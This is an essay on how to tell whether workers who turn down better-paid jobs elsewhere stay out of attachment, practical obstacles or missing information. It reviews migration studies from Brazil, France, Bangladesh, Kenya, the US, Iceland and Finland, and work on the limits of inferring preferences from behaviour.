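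Some workers may know more than that. The data are consistent with workers knowing markets within about 380 km of home in more detail, and with workers being better informed in the largest regions and in places with more internet access. The test only failed to rule these patterns out, which is weaker evidence than the rejection of eight groups.

The middle of the preferred range is about 1.5, so a 1% rise in expected pay raises the odds of choosing a place by about 1.5%. A standard method applied to the same workers gives about 0.5. Porcher and colleagues also estimate that the things besides pay that deter workers from moving are 21% smaller, in units of utility, than the standard method implies. Measured in wages, these deterrents are 74% smaller, because each unit of utility is worth only a third as much pay.

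Full knowledge of wages would be worth between 2.5% and 4.1% of welfare to the average worker who starts out knowing only which quarter of the pay ranking each city is in. It would also raise the share who move in a year from 4–7% to 9–14%. A worker who knows only that ten cities are in the top quarter has no reason to prefer any of them on pay. Once she knows the exact figures, she can ignore the cities that look worse than she thought, but one of the others may look good enough to move for. More workers would move even though they weren't too pessimistic about other places before, since the model assumes that their forecasts are right on average.

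Lowering moving costs also helps less when people know little. In the model, a 10% cut raises welfare by 4.2% to 5.6% for fully informed workers, but by 2.2% to 2.9% for workers who know only the quarters, because more of those workers move to the wrong place.

These gains assume that one worker learns the truth while everyone else carries on as before. If millions learned it at once, their moves would raise rents and lower wages in the best-paying cities. The sample also leaves out people without steady formal jobs, who may know less than the men in it. The study doesn't measure attachment separately, because K combines any affection that people from a region share for it with prices, distance and the trouble of moving.

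The study applies less directly to the machinist than to her neighbours. Porcher and colleagues measure knowledge of what a trade pays in general, and they assume that workers don't choose a city because of a personal wage there. The machinist had three firm offers, so she knew exactly what the city would pay her. She may not have known what it would cost to live there, which the study doesn't test.

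### What staying is worth if workers care more about pay

In the earlier example, 3% of machinists accepted a $12,000 raise to move, and an observer who put their wage sensitivity at 0.1 per $1,000 calculated that staying was worth $46,800 a year. Suppose the observer took the 0.1 from a model that wrongly assumed everyone knew the wages, and that the error was as large as in Brazil. The true sensitivity would then be 0.3. The log odds of staying are still 3.48, so the calculation becomes

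3.48 / 0.3 + 12 = 23.6

or about $23,600 a year. The machinists' behaviour is the same, but the estimated worth of their home has halved.

The error would also affect predictions. Doubling the raise to $24,000 would persuade only 9% to leave if the sensitivity were 0.1, but 53% if it were 0.3. An employer relying on the lower figure might decide not to offer the raise. Only the threefold ratio between the two sensitivities comes from Brazil, and nobody knows whether it holds for American machinists. But a developer who trained a system on people's moves without asking what they knew would probably make an error in the same direction, mistaking some of their ignorance for attachment to home.

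### Offers that never arrive

Knowing that another city pays well doesn't help a worker much if nobody there will hire them. Schmutz and Sidibé (2015), in *Job Search and Migration in a System of Cities*, used French payroll records for 2002 to 2007 to distinguish between a lack of job offers from other cities and the cost of moving. They inferred how often offers arrive from how often workers change jobs between cities, and the cost of moving from the wages that movers accept.

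Suppose machinists earning $50,000 rarely leave town, but those who do often take jobs paying $51,000. If the two places are otherwise similar, moving can't have cost them much, so most of the others probably never had an offer elsewhere. If nobody leaves for less than $70,000, moving is probably expensive. Ransom reports that accounting in this way for workers who get no offers reduces the estimated cost of moving by about a factor of ten. Kennan and Walker's $312,000 estimate comes from a model in which workers can move to any state without waiting for an offer.

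Manual workers seem to get especially few job offers from other cities. In *Why are Low-Skilled Workers less Mobile?*, Schmutz, Sidibé and Vidal-Naquet (2020) applied the same approach separately to male manual workers and managers in the 30 largest French urban areas. Moving cost both groups about the same, roughly €14,600 for manual workers and €14,900 for managers, but this was most of a year's average income for a manual worker and only about a third for a manager. About 2% of manual workers' job offers came from another city, compared with more than 5% of managers' offers.

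Schmutz and colleagues then simulated two policies for manual workers. Cutting their moving costs by two thirds raised migration by 10% over five years but by only 1% over 20, because some workers used the subsidy to take jobs in poorly connected cities, where they received few further offers and couldn't easily leave. Giving manual workers the same access to distant offers as managers also raised migration by 10% over five years, but by 51% over 20. The simulations hold wages and the supply of jobs fixed, which is hard to believe over 20 years, but they illustrate how a relocation grant can leave workers with fewer chances to move later.

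These models can't reliably separate people who refuse offers from people who never get them. Schmutz and Sidibé tried to explain low mobility without assuming that some workers are more attached to a place than others. Payroll records don't list refusals, so if a man in Lille turns down a job in Lyon to stay near his mother, the model can easily count his refusal as an offer that never came. The 2% probably reflects some attachment to place, just as Kennan and Walker's $312,000 probably reflects some missing offers.

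The machinists' case illustrates how much depends on this. In every row of the table, 3% of all the workers leave for a $12,000 raise and 97% stay. The rows differ only in how many workers had the offer in the first place:

| Share who had the offer | Share of those who accepted | Worth of staying if sensitivity is 0.1 | Worth of staying if sensitivity is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3% | $46,800 | $23,600 |
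| Half | 6% | $39,500 | $21,200 |
| One in ten | 30% | $20,500 | $14,800 |
| One in twenty | 60% | $7,900 | $10,600 |

In the last row, most of the workers who could leave for the raise did so, and a typical worker valued staying at less than $12,000. Someone who sees only which workers left can't tell which row describes the town. A job site with records of which users received an offer might be able to.

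### Lending people the bus fare

Field experiments avoid some of these problems by removing one obstacle for a random group of people. The best-known example comes from northern Bangladesh, where work is scarce and many families go hungry in the months before the rice harvest. In 2008 Gharad Bryan, Shyamal Chowdhury and Mushfiq Mobarak offered poor households there about $8.50 if a member went to look for work elsewhere. That was enough for a return bus ticket and a few days' food. Some households got it as a gift and others as a loan.

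The money raised the share of households that sent a migrant by about 22 percentage points, and the migrants' families ate and spent considerably more. Telling other households about jobs and wages, without offering money, had no noticeable effect. A year later, with no new offer, the households that had been offered money were still 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to send someone.

A shortage of cash alone doesn't explain this well, because most families could have saved $8.50 over a year or two if they had expected the trip to pay so well. Bryan and colleagues suggest that families so close to hunger couldn't risk a failed trip, and that they learned from a first trip whether a particular member could find work. When the researchers calibrated a model of this explanation, it didn't fully fit the numbers either.

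Higher spending also overstates how much better off the migrants were. David Lagakos, Mobarak and Michael Waugh later fitted a model to the experiment and concluded that people strongly disliked being away, for reasons other than money. They estimated that the migration subsidy raised average welfare about as much as giving people the same money with no conditions, though it did more for the poorest. So people can have good reasons to stay home even when a real obstacle also keeps them there, and removing that obstacle may be worth much less to them than the rise in their income suggests.

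But when the charity Evidence Action offered such loans to many more households in 2017, a randomised evaluation found no increase in migration, and the charity closed the programme two years later. One explanation is that the staff who handed out the loans favoured people who were likely to migrate anyway. If so, a lack of money for the fare may still be what keeps poor families from migrating, but a government that ran a similar programme could easily repeat the failure.

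### Telling people what the city pays

In Kenya, wrong beliefs about city wages seem to matter more, partly because migrants who admit to earning well can expect relatives to ask them for more money. *Hidden Income and the Perceived Returns to Migration* (Baseler 2023) found that parents underestimated their migrant children's incomes by nearly half, and by more when the children were under greater pressure to send money home. Giving rural households accurate information about urban earnings raised migration to Nairobi by about 40% over two years.

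Barnett-Howell, Baseler and Ginn (2025), in *The Role of Information and Networks in Migration*, found a smaller effect in a much larger experiment. They surveyed about 53,000 households in 560 randomly chosen villages, then ran the experiment with about 17,000 of them. On average, people underestimated what workers like themselves earned in Nairobi by 30% to 60%. They seemed to assume that all workers earned a similar premium in Nairobi over the nearest large town, but some groups, such as workers in their forties, earned a far larger one.

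Some households received a sheet of typical incomes, rents and employment rates in Nairobi. Others heard the same facts at a village meeting, or received the sheet and an offer to talk to a mentor who lived in the city. Across these groups, the share of households that sent a new migrant to Nairobi over the next 16 months rose by 1.5 percentage points, from 12.9%. The information had no clear effect on households that already had accurate beliefs about the likely migrant's earnings, which suggests it caused the increase. Barnett-Howell and colleagues conclude that a lack of information isn't the main reason most of these households don't send anyone.

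The information sheet raised new migration by 3 points among households with below-average incomes, but lowered migration by 4 points among richer households, which had started with higher expectations of Nairobi. If an AI system gives people honest figures about other places, some of them will probably decide to stay, so the number who leave is a poor measure of its success.

Households that received only the sheet earned about $54 more over the year than households that received nothing, which earned $672, although the estimate is imprecise. They were only 1.8 percentage points more likely to have someone in Nairobi. If the extra migrants had produced the whole gain, each would have had to bring in about $3,000, more than four times what a typical household earned. Neighbours who had not received the sheet also earned more, although they were no more likely to migrate. Most of the gain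 must have come from something else, perhaps higher local wages or better choices by people who would have migrated anyway, so it doesn't measure what the stayers had been missing.

### Who would still refuse

An experiment that removes one obstacle to moving leaves the rest in place, so people who still don't move may be attached to home or may face another obstacle. A survey can remove several obstacles at once in hypothetical scenarios. Koşar, Ransom and van der Klaauw (2019), in *Understanding migration aversion using elicited counterfactual choice probabilities*, did this in two waves of a consumer survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Their scenarios varied in income, housing, distance from family and friends, the neighbours' values and the cost of moving.

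A question of this kind might offer the machinist her present life, the same life with a 20% raise in a town four hours away, or a 40% raise in a city where she knows nobody. She might put her chances of choosing them at 80%, 15% and 5%. The researchers can then change one feature, such as the raise, and see how her answers shift. If adding $10,000 a year to the pay offsets moving the town three hours farther from her mother, being three hours closer is worth $10,000 a year to her.

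According to Ransom's review, 47% of people classified themselves as rooted (strongly embedded where they lived), 42% as mobile (open to moving if an opportunity arose), and 11% as stuck (wanting to move but unable to). Ransom puts the average cost of moving at $155,000 for rooted people and below $27,000 for each of the other groups.

These survey results are the best evidence in the migration literature that many people stay because they want to. The rooted were still unwilling to leave for an ordinary raise when the survey's scenarios guaranteed them a job and full information. If only obstacles had kept them in place, those guarantees should have changed their minds. People who called themselves stuck did become willing to leave, much as one would expect if obstacles had been holding them back.

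The dollar amounts are less reliable than the pattern. The average cost for everyone is $54,000, but if 47% of people had a cost of $155,000, the average would be about $73,000 even if everyone else's cost were zero. The figures probably come from separate calculations, so it would be a mistake to combine them or to treat $155,000 as what a particular rooted person would accept to leave.

Koşar and colleagues find that closeness to family and friends is one of the main influences on where people choose to live, along with income, neighbours who share their values, and the expense and psychological strain of moving. Ransom notes that work and family are also the most common reasons people give for moves they have actually made, which makes the survey answers more believable. But the $155,000 reflects duty to relatives as well as pleasure in their company.

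All these answers are hypothetical, and people don't always do what they say they will. In Barnett-Howell and colleagues' experiment, 27% of the households that received no information planned to send a migrant to Nairobi within a year, but only 13% had sent one after 16 months. If Americans are equally optimistic about moving, the survey understates how hard it is to get them to leave. But this wouldn't mean they are more attached to their communities. Some of the Kenyan households probably changed their minds, and others probably ran into obstacles that a hypothetical question leaves out. Asking people for the percentage chance that they would move, instead of a yes or no, should reduce the problem because those who doubt they would go can say so.

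The labels can also mislead. Some people who call themselves rooted may once have been stuck, as McMillan Lequieu suspected of some long-term residents. Others may face an obstacle they don't know about. A worker who badly underestimates what the city pays doesn't feel stuck, because she sees no reason to leave. The 11% counts only people who know what is stopping them, so the true share is probably higher.

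Even if we take the shares at face value, we shouldn't assume that everyone who stays is attached to their community. Only about 3% of Americans change state in a year, so even if everyone who leaves is mobile or stuck, about half of those who stay must be people who don't call themselves rooted. Most of that half are mobile people who would consider leaving for a good enough offer.

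## What repeated refusals add to a single refusal

A mobile worker will probably accept a good offer eventually, so those who keep refusing should increasingly be workers who don't want to leave or can't. How much an observer learns from each further refusal depends on whether the worker's reasons change from year to year.

### Ten refusals in a row

The following example is illustrative. Suppose the workers in a town divide as the people in Koşar and colleagues' survey did, with 47% rooted, 42% mobile and 11% stuck, and each gets one good offer a year. A rooted worker refuses with probability 0.99 because she wants to stay. A stuck worker also refuses with probability 0.99, because she can't sell her house or has nobody else to look after her mother. A mobile worker refuses with probability 0.85. (These probabilities are invented.)

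To find who is left after ten refusals, multiply each group's starting share by its chance of refusing ten times:

rooted: 0.47 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.425

mobile: 0.42 × 0.85¹⁰ = 0.083

stuck: 0.11 × 0.99¹⁰ = 0.099

These add up to 0.607, and dividing each by the total gives shares of about 70%, 14% and 16%. The same calculation works for any number of refusals:

| Refusals | Rooted | Mobile | Stuck | Rooted workers per stuck worker |
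|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 42% | 11% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 4.3 |
| 3 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 4.3 |
| 10 | 70% | 14% | 16% | 4.3 |
| 20 | 78% | 3% | 18% | 4.3 |

Ten refusals make it unlikely that a worker is open to offers. But they don't show whether she wants to stay or can't leave, because workers in either situation refuse equally often. Each refusal should therefore raise the probability an observer assigns to both explanations by the same proportion.

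In practice, the two probabilities may not be exactly equal. If stuck workers refused with probability 0.97, ten refusals would raise the ratio from 4.3 to 5.2. But the observer could use that difference only if they knew it existed and which group refused more often.

The calculation also treats every refusal as a fresh decision, and so as new evidence. Suppose instead that each worker's reasons last all ten years. The 15% of mobile workers who are willing to go would accept the first offer, and the rest would refuse all ten, perhaps because they have children in the local school. The nine later refusals would then add no evidence, and the shares would stay at 50%, 38% and 12% however many offers came.

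### Whether tastes start afresh each year

Most migration models assume that a person's reasons for refusing to move are new each year, because they draw the random part of utility again each year. Ransom lists this among the assumptions that keep the models tractable. Howard and Shao compared the models' predictions with data that tracked the state of residence of a 1% sample of Americans with credit reports from 2004 to 2018.

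The share of people living in a different state from the one they lived in t years earlier grows roughly with the square root of t. If the share is 3% after one year, it is about 6% after four years and 9% after nine. The same pattern appears over 25 years in an older household survey. Moving-cost models instead predict nearly linear growth, with the share reaching up to 27% after nine years. In these models, people who move face the full moving cost again if they go back and have no lasting reason to do so. Few therefore return, and each year's moves add to the number of people living elsewhere. The predicted growth remains nearly linear even when the model accounts for people's ages, home states and previous locations.

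Howard and Shao's model has no moving costs. Each person likes some places more than others, and these tastes change slowly, with a correlation of about 0.99 from one year to the next. A person moves when another place becomes more appealing to her than the one she lives in. The difference in appeal between two places behaves much like a random walk, which takes a small random step each year. Many of these steps cancel out, so the typical distance a random walk covers grows with the square root of time. The share of people who have changed states grows in the same way. Someone who has just moved is still close to indifferent between her old and new homes, so a small change can lead her to move back.

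Howard and Shao's model also forecast better than the moving-cost model. They used people's locations in 2004 to predict where those people would live in each later year, and scored the predictions by how much probability they gave to what really happened. By 2018, the moving-cost model scored about 0.12 log points per person below the best possible score, and their model scored 0.014 below it.

If tastes are this persistent, a tenth refusal adds much less evidence than a tenth independent decision would. It still adds some, because the worker has stayed through another year of small changes. In the model, long-term residents are more attached than newcomers because those who liked the place less have already left, not because living there longer strengthens attachment.

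The square-root pattern is good evidence against the assumption of fresh tastes, but weaker evidence that people stay out of love for a place. Howard and Shao acknowledge that a flexible enough moving-cost model could also fit the pattern, for instance if the cost of leaving rose with time spent in a place and the cost of returning were low. The lasting part of utility in their model also covers much more than affection, including a job or parents nearby, and would even include the effect of owning a house that nobody will buy for ten years.

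The choice between the models greatly affects what can be inferred about welfare from where people live. Howard and Shao used each model to estimate which states became better to live in between 2005 and 2018. With persistent tastes, the biggest improvements were in the South and West, where populations had grown, while New England and the Rust Belt were among the places that fell furthest behind. The moving-cost model's results tended to point the other way, with a correlation of −0.50 between the two sets. The moving-cost model responds mainly to changes in the rate of net migration, and although people kept moving to the South and West, growth in that rate had slowed.

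Neither model is reliable on its own here. The moving-cost model implies that two years after Hurricane Katrina, Louisiana was a better place to live than before the storm. In the persistent-taste model, people respond at once to a lasting change in a state's appeal, which is too fast for places like the Rust Belt that have declined for decades. Howard and Shao show that the response becomes more gradual when the model includes housing that wears out slowly.

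### Telling attachment from moving costs

Rawat and Rust describe a general reason why a yearly benefit from living at home and a one-time cost of moving can explain the same refusals. Give every situation a number, h, and change the reward as follows:

new reward = old reward + β × expected h next year − h now

A person who maximises the new reward acts as she did under the old one. Suppose living in the town is worth $12,000 a year to the machinist, her discount factor β is 0.95, and h is $240,000 in the town and zero in the city. Under the new reward, another year in the town is worth nothing extra, but leaving costs $228,000 and coming back pays $228,000.

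A worker who moved away would face an ordinary moving cost again if she came back. This is the main difference between the two explanations, and it shows up only in people who have left. We would learn very little about it from workers who have never lived elsewhere, however many times they refused.

In *Fast Locations and Slowing Mobility*, Coate and Mangum (2026) therefore looked at whether people who live away from home go back. They used a large census survey that records where people were born, where they live and where they lived a year earlier. They divided the country into 69 large metropolitan areas and a remainder, and defined home by birthplace. Of Americans living at home, 2.2% left in a year, compared with 5.6% of those born in the United States but living away from home. That gap could have many causes. But when people who were away from home moved, 17.5% of them chose home,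 although they had dozens of other options.

From these patterns, Coate and Mangum estimate that people value home about as much as a 0.6 standard deviation improvement in a city's overall quality. The estimate ranges from 0.31 for graduates in their thirties to 0.85 for people in their twenties without a degree. Natives of an area were less likely to leave if their parents were more likely to have been born there too. The same measure didn't predict whether newcomers left, which suggests that natives stay more because of family roots than because the place is attractive. But family roots didn't seem to draw back people who had left.

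Moving frictions remain large in these estimates. For people in their twenties without a degree, home adds 0.35 units of utility a year, while any move subtracts about 8 units once, before allowing for distance. With a discount factor of 0.95, a permanent gain of 0.35 units a year is worth about 7 units, so attachment and friction are similar in size. For graduates in their thirties, home is worth less than 4 units by the same calculation, while a move subtracts 9.5.

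By contrast, when Howard and Shao included both persistent tastes and moving costs, the moving costs were only about a hundredth of those in a model without persistent tastes. They separated tastes from costs by comparing migration over one year with migration over ten. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Coate and Mangum's model allows a lasting personal taste only for home. If a woman from Ohio has settled in Denver and come to love it, her reluctance to leave will mostly show up in the model as a moving cost.

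Coate and Mangum also observe each person only once, so they can't follow anyone through a series of decisions. They estimate the value of home from people who have already left it at least once, and who were probably less attached to it than people who never left.

Refusals can also become more common without anyone's tastes changing. The western cities that drew migrants in the twentieth century now have more residents who were born there, often to local parents. In Coate and Mangum's simulations, these changes alone lowered the yearly migration rate by 0.22 percentage points between 1980 and the 2010s, almost entirely in places with high turnover. Population ageing alone lowered it by 0.65 points. An AI system that compared refusals across decades could mistake either change for stronger attachment to home.

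### Whether people can build new ties

If time in a place does create attachment, a worker may have a different reason for her tenth refusal than for her first. The machinist might refuse in the first year because her house won't sell, and in the sixth because she coaches a girls' football team and no longer wants to go.

Tulsa Remote, a programme in Oklahoma, tries to create such ties deliberately. Since 2018 it has offered remote workers $10,000 to move to Tulsa and stay for at least a year. It also introduces them to volunteer groups, local organisations and existing community networks. In a report sponsored by the programme, *The Effects of Tulsa Remote on Inducing Moves to Tulsa*, Bartik (2025) estimates that 58% to 70% of participants wouldn't have moved without the offer. Most participants therefore probably had no strong attachment to Tulsa beforehand.

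Many people who moved to Tulsa through its relocation programme seem to have settled there. Brookings' *Work-from-anywhere as a public policy* describes a June 2021 survey that compared participants with applicants who had been accepted but hadn't come. Among respondents who had moved in the previous three years, 54% of participants expected to be in the same city five years later, against 35% of the comparison group. That gap is partly artificial, because some of the comparison group had already scheduled their move to Tulsa. The figure for rejected applicants was similar (34%), but only 1.4% of them replied to the survey.

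*Location-specificity and relocation incentive programs for remote workers* (2024) reports that Tulsa Remote increased people's willingness to stay and that involvement in the community was a key driver. Cheap housing could be another driver. After adjusting for rents, participants' incomes grew by $26,500 a year more than those of accepted applicants who didn't move to Tulsa. Tulsa Remote reports that 80% of those who answered its 2025 survey had stayed for two years, but people who had left were probably less likely to answer.

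The participants also differ from most workers in declining towns. According to the Upjohn Institute's *Each dollar spent drawing remote workers to Tulsa delivers $4 benefit*, the programme prefers well-paid technology workers, and all the participants had applied to move. Ransom points out that nobody has formally evaluated the many programmes that offer only money, so researchers can't yet say how much the introductions add. The evidence supports only the conclusion that some people who are willing to move can become attached to a new place within a few years. That makes it risky for an AI system to treat refusals from different years as repeated measurements of one fixed preference.

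### Why more behaviour may not settle the question

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) study a more general version of the problem of telling rooted workers from stuck ones. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all her biases. They suppose that an AI system already knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so watching her would teach it nothing more.

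Even after repeated refusals, any reward function fits the machinist's behaviour when combined with a suitable planner. She could love the town and plan well, hate the town and reliably choose whatever she likes least, or want nothing in particular and refuse offers by habit. Watching her in more situations wouldn't show which explanation is right, because each can be made to fit those as well.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, fails here because the odd explanations are very simple. Each needs little more than a list of what the person does, whereas a realistic account must describe both her wants and her particular biases. For any realistic account, there is another of about the same length in which all her wants are reversed. Part of the argument is informal, since the length of a description depends on the language used to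 write it.

Nobody seriously believes that the machinist hates everything she chooses, but the result shows that ruling this out requires assumptions about people that a developer has to supply because they can't be inferred from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Some are easy to accept, such as the assumption that people don't systematically pursue what they hate, but others are much more contentious. If a worker says every spring that she will move next year and never does, one observer may think she is procrastinating and another that she is happy where she is.

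Less extreme assumptions reduce the ambiguity without removing it. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly which reward functions remain possible under several common models of behaviour. It concludes that developers can't realistically expect to eliminate the ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains. The earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines how wrong a model of behaviour can be before it leads to the wrong reward function. It cites a study by Freedman, Shah and Dragan of what happens when a system is wrong about which options a person had. A system would make that mistake if it assumed that a stuck worker could have taken the city job.

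More data can't correct such a mistake if both explanations predict the same data. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose two possible worlds would produce identical records but require different actions. Any method that relies only on the records must choose each action with the same probability in both worlds, so its chances of being right in each can't add up to more than one. It will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them, however long the records are.

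This describes the worst case, and a system can do better on average if it knows how common each case is. With 4.3 rooted workers for every stuck one, always guessing "rooted" would be right for 81% of the people in those two groups. But it would be wrong about every stuck worker, and stuck workers most need help to leave.

Inattention causes a similar problem. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a person's choice between two options as depending on the strength of her preference multiplied by how much attention she pays. A worker with a strong preference who half-reads a job listing can therefore behave like one with a weak preference who reads it carefully, and repeating the same comparison doesn't show which is which. Even when the system knows how attentive a worker is, halving her attention cuts the most it can learn from one choice to a quarter. The system may learn less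 from ten listings that a worker scrolled past than from one that she read and declined.

A system can at least avoid false confidence by estimating preferences and errors together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models playing games, so doubt about why a player made a move carries over into the estimate of its preferences. Applied to workers, the method would leave both explanations open, and it couldn't distinguish between them without outside information. In the example, the ratio of 4.3 likewise comes entirely from the survey.

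### What would break the tie

To tell rooted workers from stuck ones, an observer needs a situation in which they would act differently. Suppose a worker has refused ten offers, and then a buyer agrees to pay a fair price for her house. Her response to the next offer separates the two groups better than the previous ten refusals did. Assume that if she was stuck, she now refuses with probability 0.5, while the probabilities for rooted and mobile workers stay the same. If she accepts, the chance that she was stuck rises from 16% to 75%. If she refuses, it falls to 9%, and the ratio of rooted to stuck workers doubles to about 8.5.

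A temporary job would help separate attachment from a moving cost. Suppose an employer offers the machinist $20,000 extra to spend one year in the city, with all her expenses paid and a guaranteed return home. If living in the town is worth $12,000 a year to her, she gains by going. If leaving itself costs her $228,000, she should refuse. The two reward functions predict the same behaviour only while the consequences of leaving stay the same. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments can identify her rewards up to a constant. But the proof assumes that she plans well, and Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour can't justify that assumption.

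Identifying mistaken beliefs requires a different comparison. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) describes a procedure that first infers people's tastes from choices between options with certain outcomes, because beliefs about the outcomes can't affect those choices. It then infers their beliefs from choices between uncertain options. An adviser could first ask the machinist whether she would accept a job guaranteed for ten years and a house at a fixed rent, then ask about the same job at ordinary city rents. If she would accept the first offer but not the second, worries about rents or job security probably explain more of her refusals than love of the town does.

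Most records of behaviour contain none of this. A job site could record which offers each worker received and whether she could have accepted them, and ask her why she refused. *Provenance and Authorization* lists direct and reliable statements of preference among the things that can separate otherwise identical cases. Workers aren't always reliable about their own reasons, but they usually know when a practical obstacle, such as an unsold house, is keeping them from moving.

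## What happened to people who were moved or won the chance to move

A worker who turned down higher pay to stay in her community can't say how her life would have gone if she had moved, even if she knows exactly why she refused. People who chose to move are a poor guide because they may have differed from her before they left.

Disasters and lotteries are useful for studying the effects of moving because they lead people to move for reasons unrelated to their tastes or talents. Whether lava reaches a house doesn't depend on how ambitious its owner is, and a random draw for visas doesn't favour applicants who will do well abroad. So people who lost their houses or won visas should have been similar beforehand, on average, to those who didn't, and researchers can attribute later differences to the disaster or lottery.

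Some people stay despite the push and others would have left without it, so estimating the effect of moving takes one more step. Suppose 60% of lottery winners move, 20% of losers move anyway, and winners earn $4,000 a year more on average. If winning affects income only by getting people to move, the whole difference comes from the 40 in every 100 winners who moved because they won, so moving raised their incomes by an average of $10,000. Economists call them compliers because they move if they win and stay if they lose. The $10,000 doesn't apply to the 40% who would stay even if they won, and the machinist probably has more in common with them.

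### A volcano beside a fishing town

In January 1973 a volcano erupted without warning at the edge of a prosperous fishing town on Iceland's Westman Islands. All 5,200 residents had to leave within hours. Over the next five months, lava and ash destroyed about 30% of the houses, and the government paid the owners the cost of replacing them. The harbour survived, the fishing companies were back to normal production by 1974, and most residents returned.

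In *The Gift of Moving* (2017), Nakamura, Sigurdsson and Steinsson compared people who had lost their houses with people who hadn't. Before the eruption, the two groups' houses had been worth almost the same, and their residents were similar in age, family size and, among adults, schooling. By the end of 1975, 42% of the people who had lost their houses had not returned, compared with 27% of the others.

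Losing the house made people who were under 25 at the time 11.4 percentage points more likely to leave for good, and as adults they earned about $3,000 a year more than people whose houses had survived. Dividing the second number by the first gives a gain of nearly $27,000 a year for each young person who left because of the lava. After adjusting for age, sex and ties to the islands, Nakamura and colleagues put the gain at $27,500, or 83% of what the comparison group earned. These young people also got almost four more years of schooling.

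The same division makes the result very uncertain, because it multiplies the $3,000 gap, and any error in it, by almost nine. The reported standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $9,000 to $46,000 a year. The published version, *The Gift of Moving* (2022), stresses this uncertainty and compares children with heads of households instead of dividing people at age 25. It still finds large gains for the children and a slight loss for their parents. In the 2017 version, the loss for the older group was too small to distinguish from zero.

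Among people under 25 at the time of the eruption, those who moved went on to earn about $2,000 a year less than those who stayed. This simple comparison wrongly suggests that moving lowered their earnings. The gap probably arose because people often leave a prosperous town after something has gone wrong for them. An AI system trained on records of who moved and what they earned would have advised the young islanders to stay.

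Average incomes would also have been misleading. The town was one of the richest in Iceland, and most of the people who left went to places with lower average incomes. Nakamura and colleagues explain the gains by comparative advantage. A fishing town pays well for people suited to fishing but has little to offer someone who would make a good lawyer or programmer. The people who moved because of the lava were more likely than other residents to come from highly educated families, which fits this explanation.

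Under the wage equation that Card and colleagues used, which gives each place a single pay premium for everyone, the results would mean that the islands had a low premium but unusually able residents. Nakamura and colleagues find this less convincing because the islanders had little schooling. If they are right, a place can be good for most of its workers and still be a bad match for a few, and an AI system that has data only on average pay can't identify those few.

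The government's payments might also explain part of the gain. A family with cash in place of a house could more easily rent in the capital while a child studied there. If some families sent children to study there without moving permanently, the estimated gain from moving would include some of the benefit of the cash.

For the young, the result favours the income view. Higher pay did not obviously make the rest of their lives worse. In the 2017 version, movers were less likely to die before 50 or to draw a disability pension early, and more likely to marry. It is also hard to treat staying as a child's revealed preference when the parents made the decision. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that moving was worth about $440,000 in lifetime earnings to an 18-year-old, and they suggest that parents may not have understood how much their children would gain.

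The machinist is closer in age to the parents, who gained nothing in earnings. Of every 100 young people who lost their houses, about 28 would have left anyway, 11 left because of the lava, and 60 returned to the islands. The $27,500 is the average gain for only the 11, and it would be the same whether the 60 would have doubled or halved their earnings in the capital.

### Losing the place itself

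Unlike most of the Icelanders, the Finns who lost their homes in the Second World War could not go back. Finland ceded territory to the Soviet Union and evacuated 430,000 people from it, about 11% of Finland's population. The government gave displaced farmers land with soil and climate similar to what they had lost, and settled former neighbours near one another. From 1948 the farmers could sell their new farms and live anywhere in Finland.

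In *Habit Formation and the Misallocation of Labor* (2019), Sarvimäki, Uusitalo and Jäntti found that displaced farmers were more likely to leave agriculture and had much higher incomes in the long run. According to a World Bank blog post on the research, the researchers used census records and 1971 tax records to follow men who were 14 to 32 and working in agriculture at the time of the war. They compared these men with farmers elsewhere in Finland, farmers just on the Finnish side of the new border, and farmers in the places where the displaced men resettled. Each comparison is probably biased in its own way, but all three showed a gain, ranging from 11% to 28% of annual income.

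If the whole gain came from leaving farming, the men who gave it up because of the resettlement gained 70% to 80% in income. The calculation is the same as in Iceland. For example, if resettlement led 20 of every 100 men to give up farming and raised the average income of all 100 by 15%, each of the 20 would have gained 75%.

Sarvimäki and colleagues argue that the other farmers stayed because people form a habit of living in a particular place, and that resettlement broke this habit for the displaced farmers. A farmer might refuse a good job in town to stay on land he has worked for years, but not to stay on a replacement farm. One displaced farmer said that since he couldn't go back to his old land, "it does not matter where I live".

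On this reading, higher income doesn't mean that the farmers were better off. Suppose a farmer earns 100 on his land, could earn 170 in town, and values living on his own land at another 80. He is right to stay, because staying is worth 180 to him and moving is worth 170. After the war he has a new farm that pays 100 and means nothing to him, so he is right to take the job in town. His income has risen by 70, but he is worse off by 10 than before the war.

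Now suppose the old land was worth only 20 to him, and he had stayed because he had never seriously considered leaving. Then resettlement raised his welfare by 50. Income records look the same in both cases, so they can't show whether staying had been a mistake. The World Bank post makes a similar objection to pushing farmers off their land for their own good, because the research doesn't put a value on what the farmers lost.

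Other possible explanations are that the new farms were worse, or that moving changed the farmers' education, contacts or knowledge of other jobs. Sarvimäki and colleagues tested several of these and found only limited support. But the results don't show that attachment grows with time in a place. A farmer who had always loved one valley, as in Howard and Shao's model of lasting tastes, would also stop turning down town jobs once he lost it.

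Finns displaced from towns ended up with lower incomes than they would otherwise have had. *The Long-Term Effects of Forced Migration* (2010), an earlier version of the research, found gains only among men from rural areas and attributed them to a faster shift to modern occupations and to towns. Finland was industrialising at the time, and about half its workers were still in agriculture. A machinist already has the kind of job that many of the farmers moved into, so their gains are a poor guide to what she would gain by moving.

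Hurricane Katrina flooded 80% of New Orleans in August 2005. In *The Economic Impact of Hurricane Katrina on its Victims*, Deryugina, Kawano and Levitt (2018) used tax records from 1999 to 2013 to follow people who had been living there before the storm. They compared these people with households in similar cities, weighted to match the victims' earlier incomes, ages, families and home ownership. They didn't use residents of dry streets in New Orleans for comparison because the storm changed jobs and prices across the whole city.

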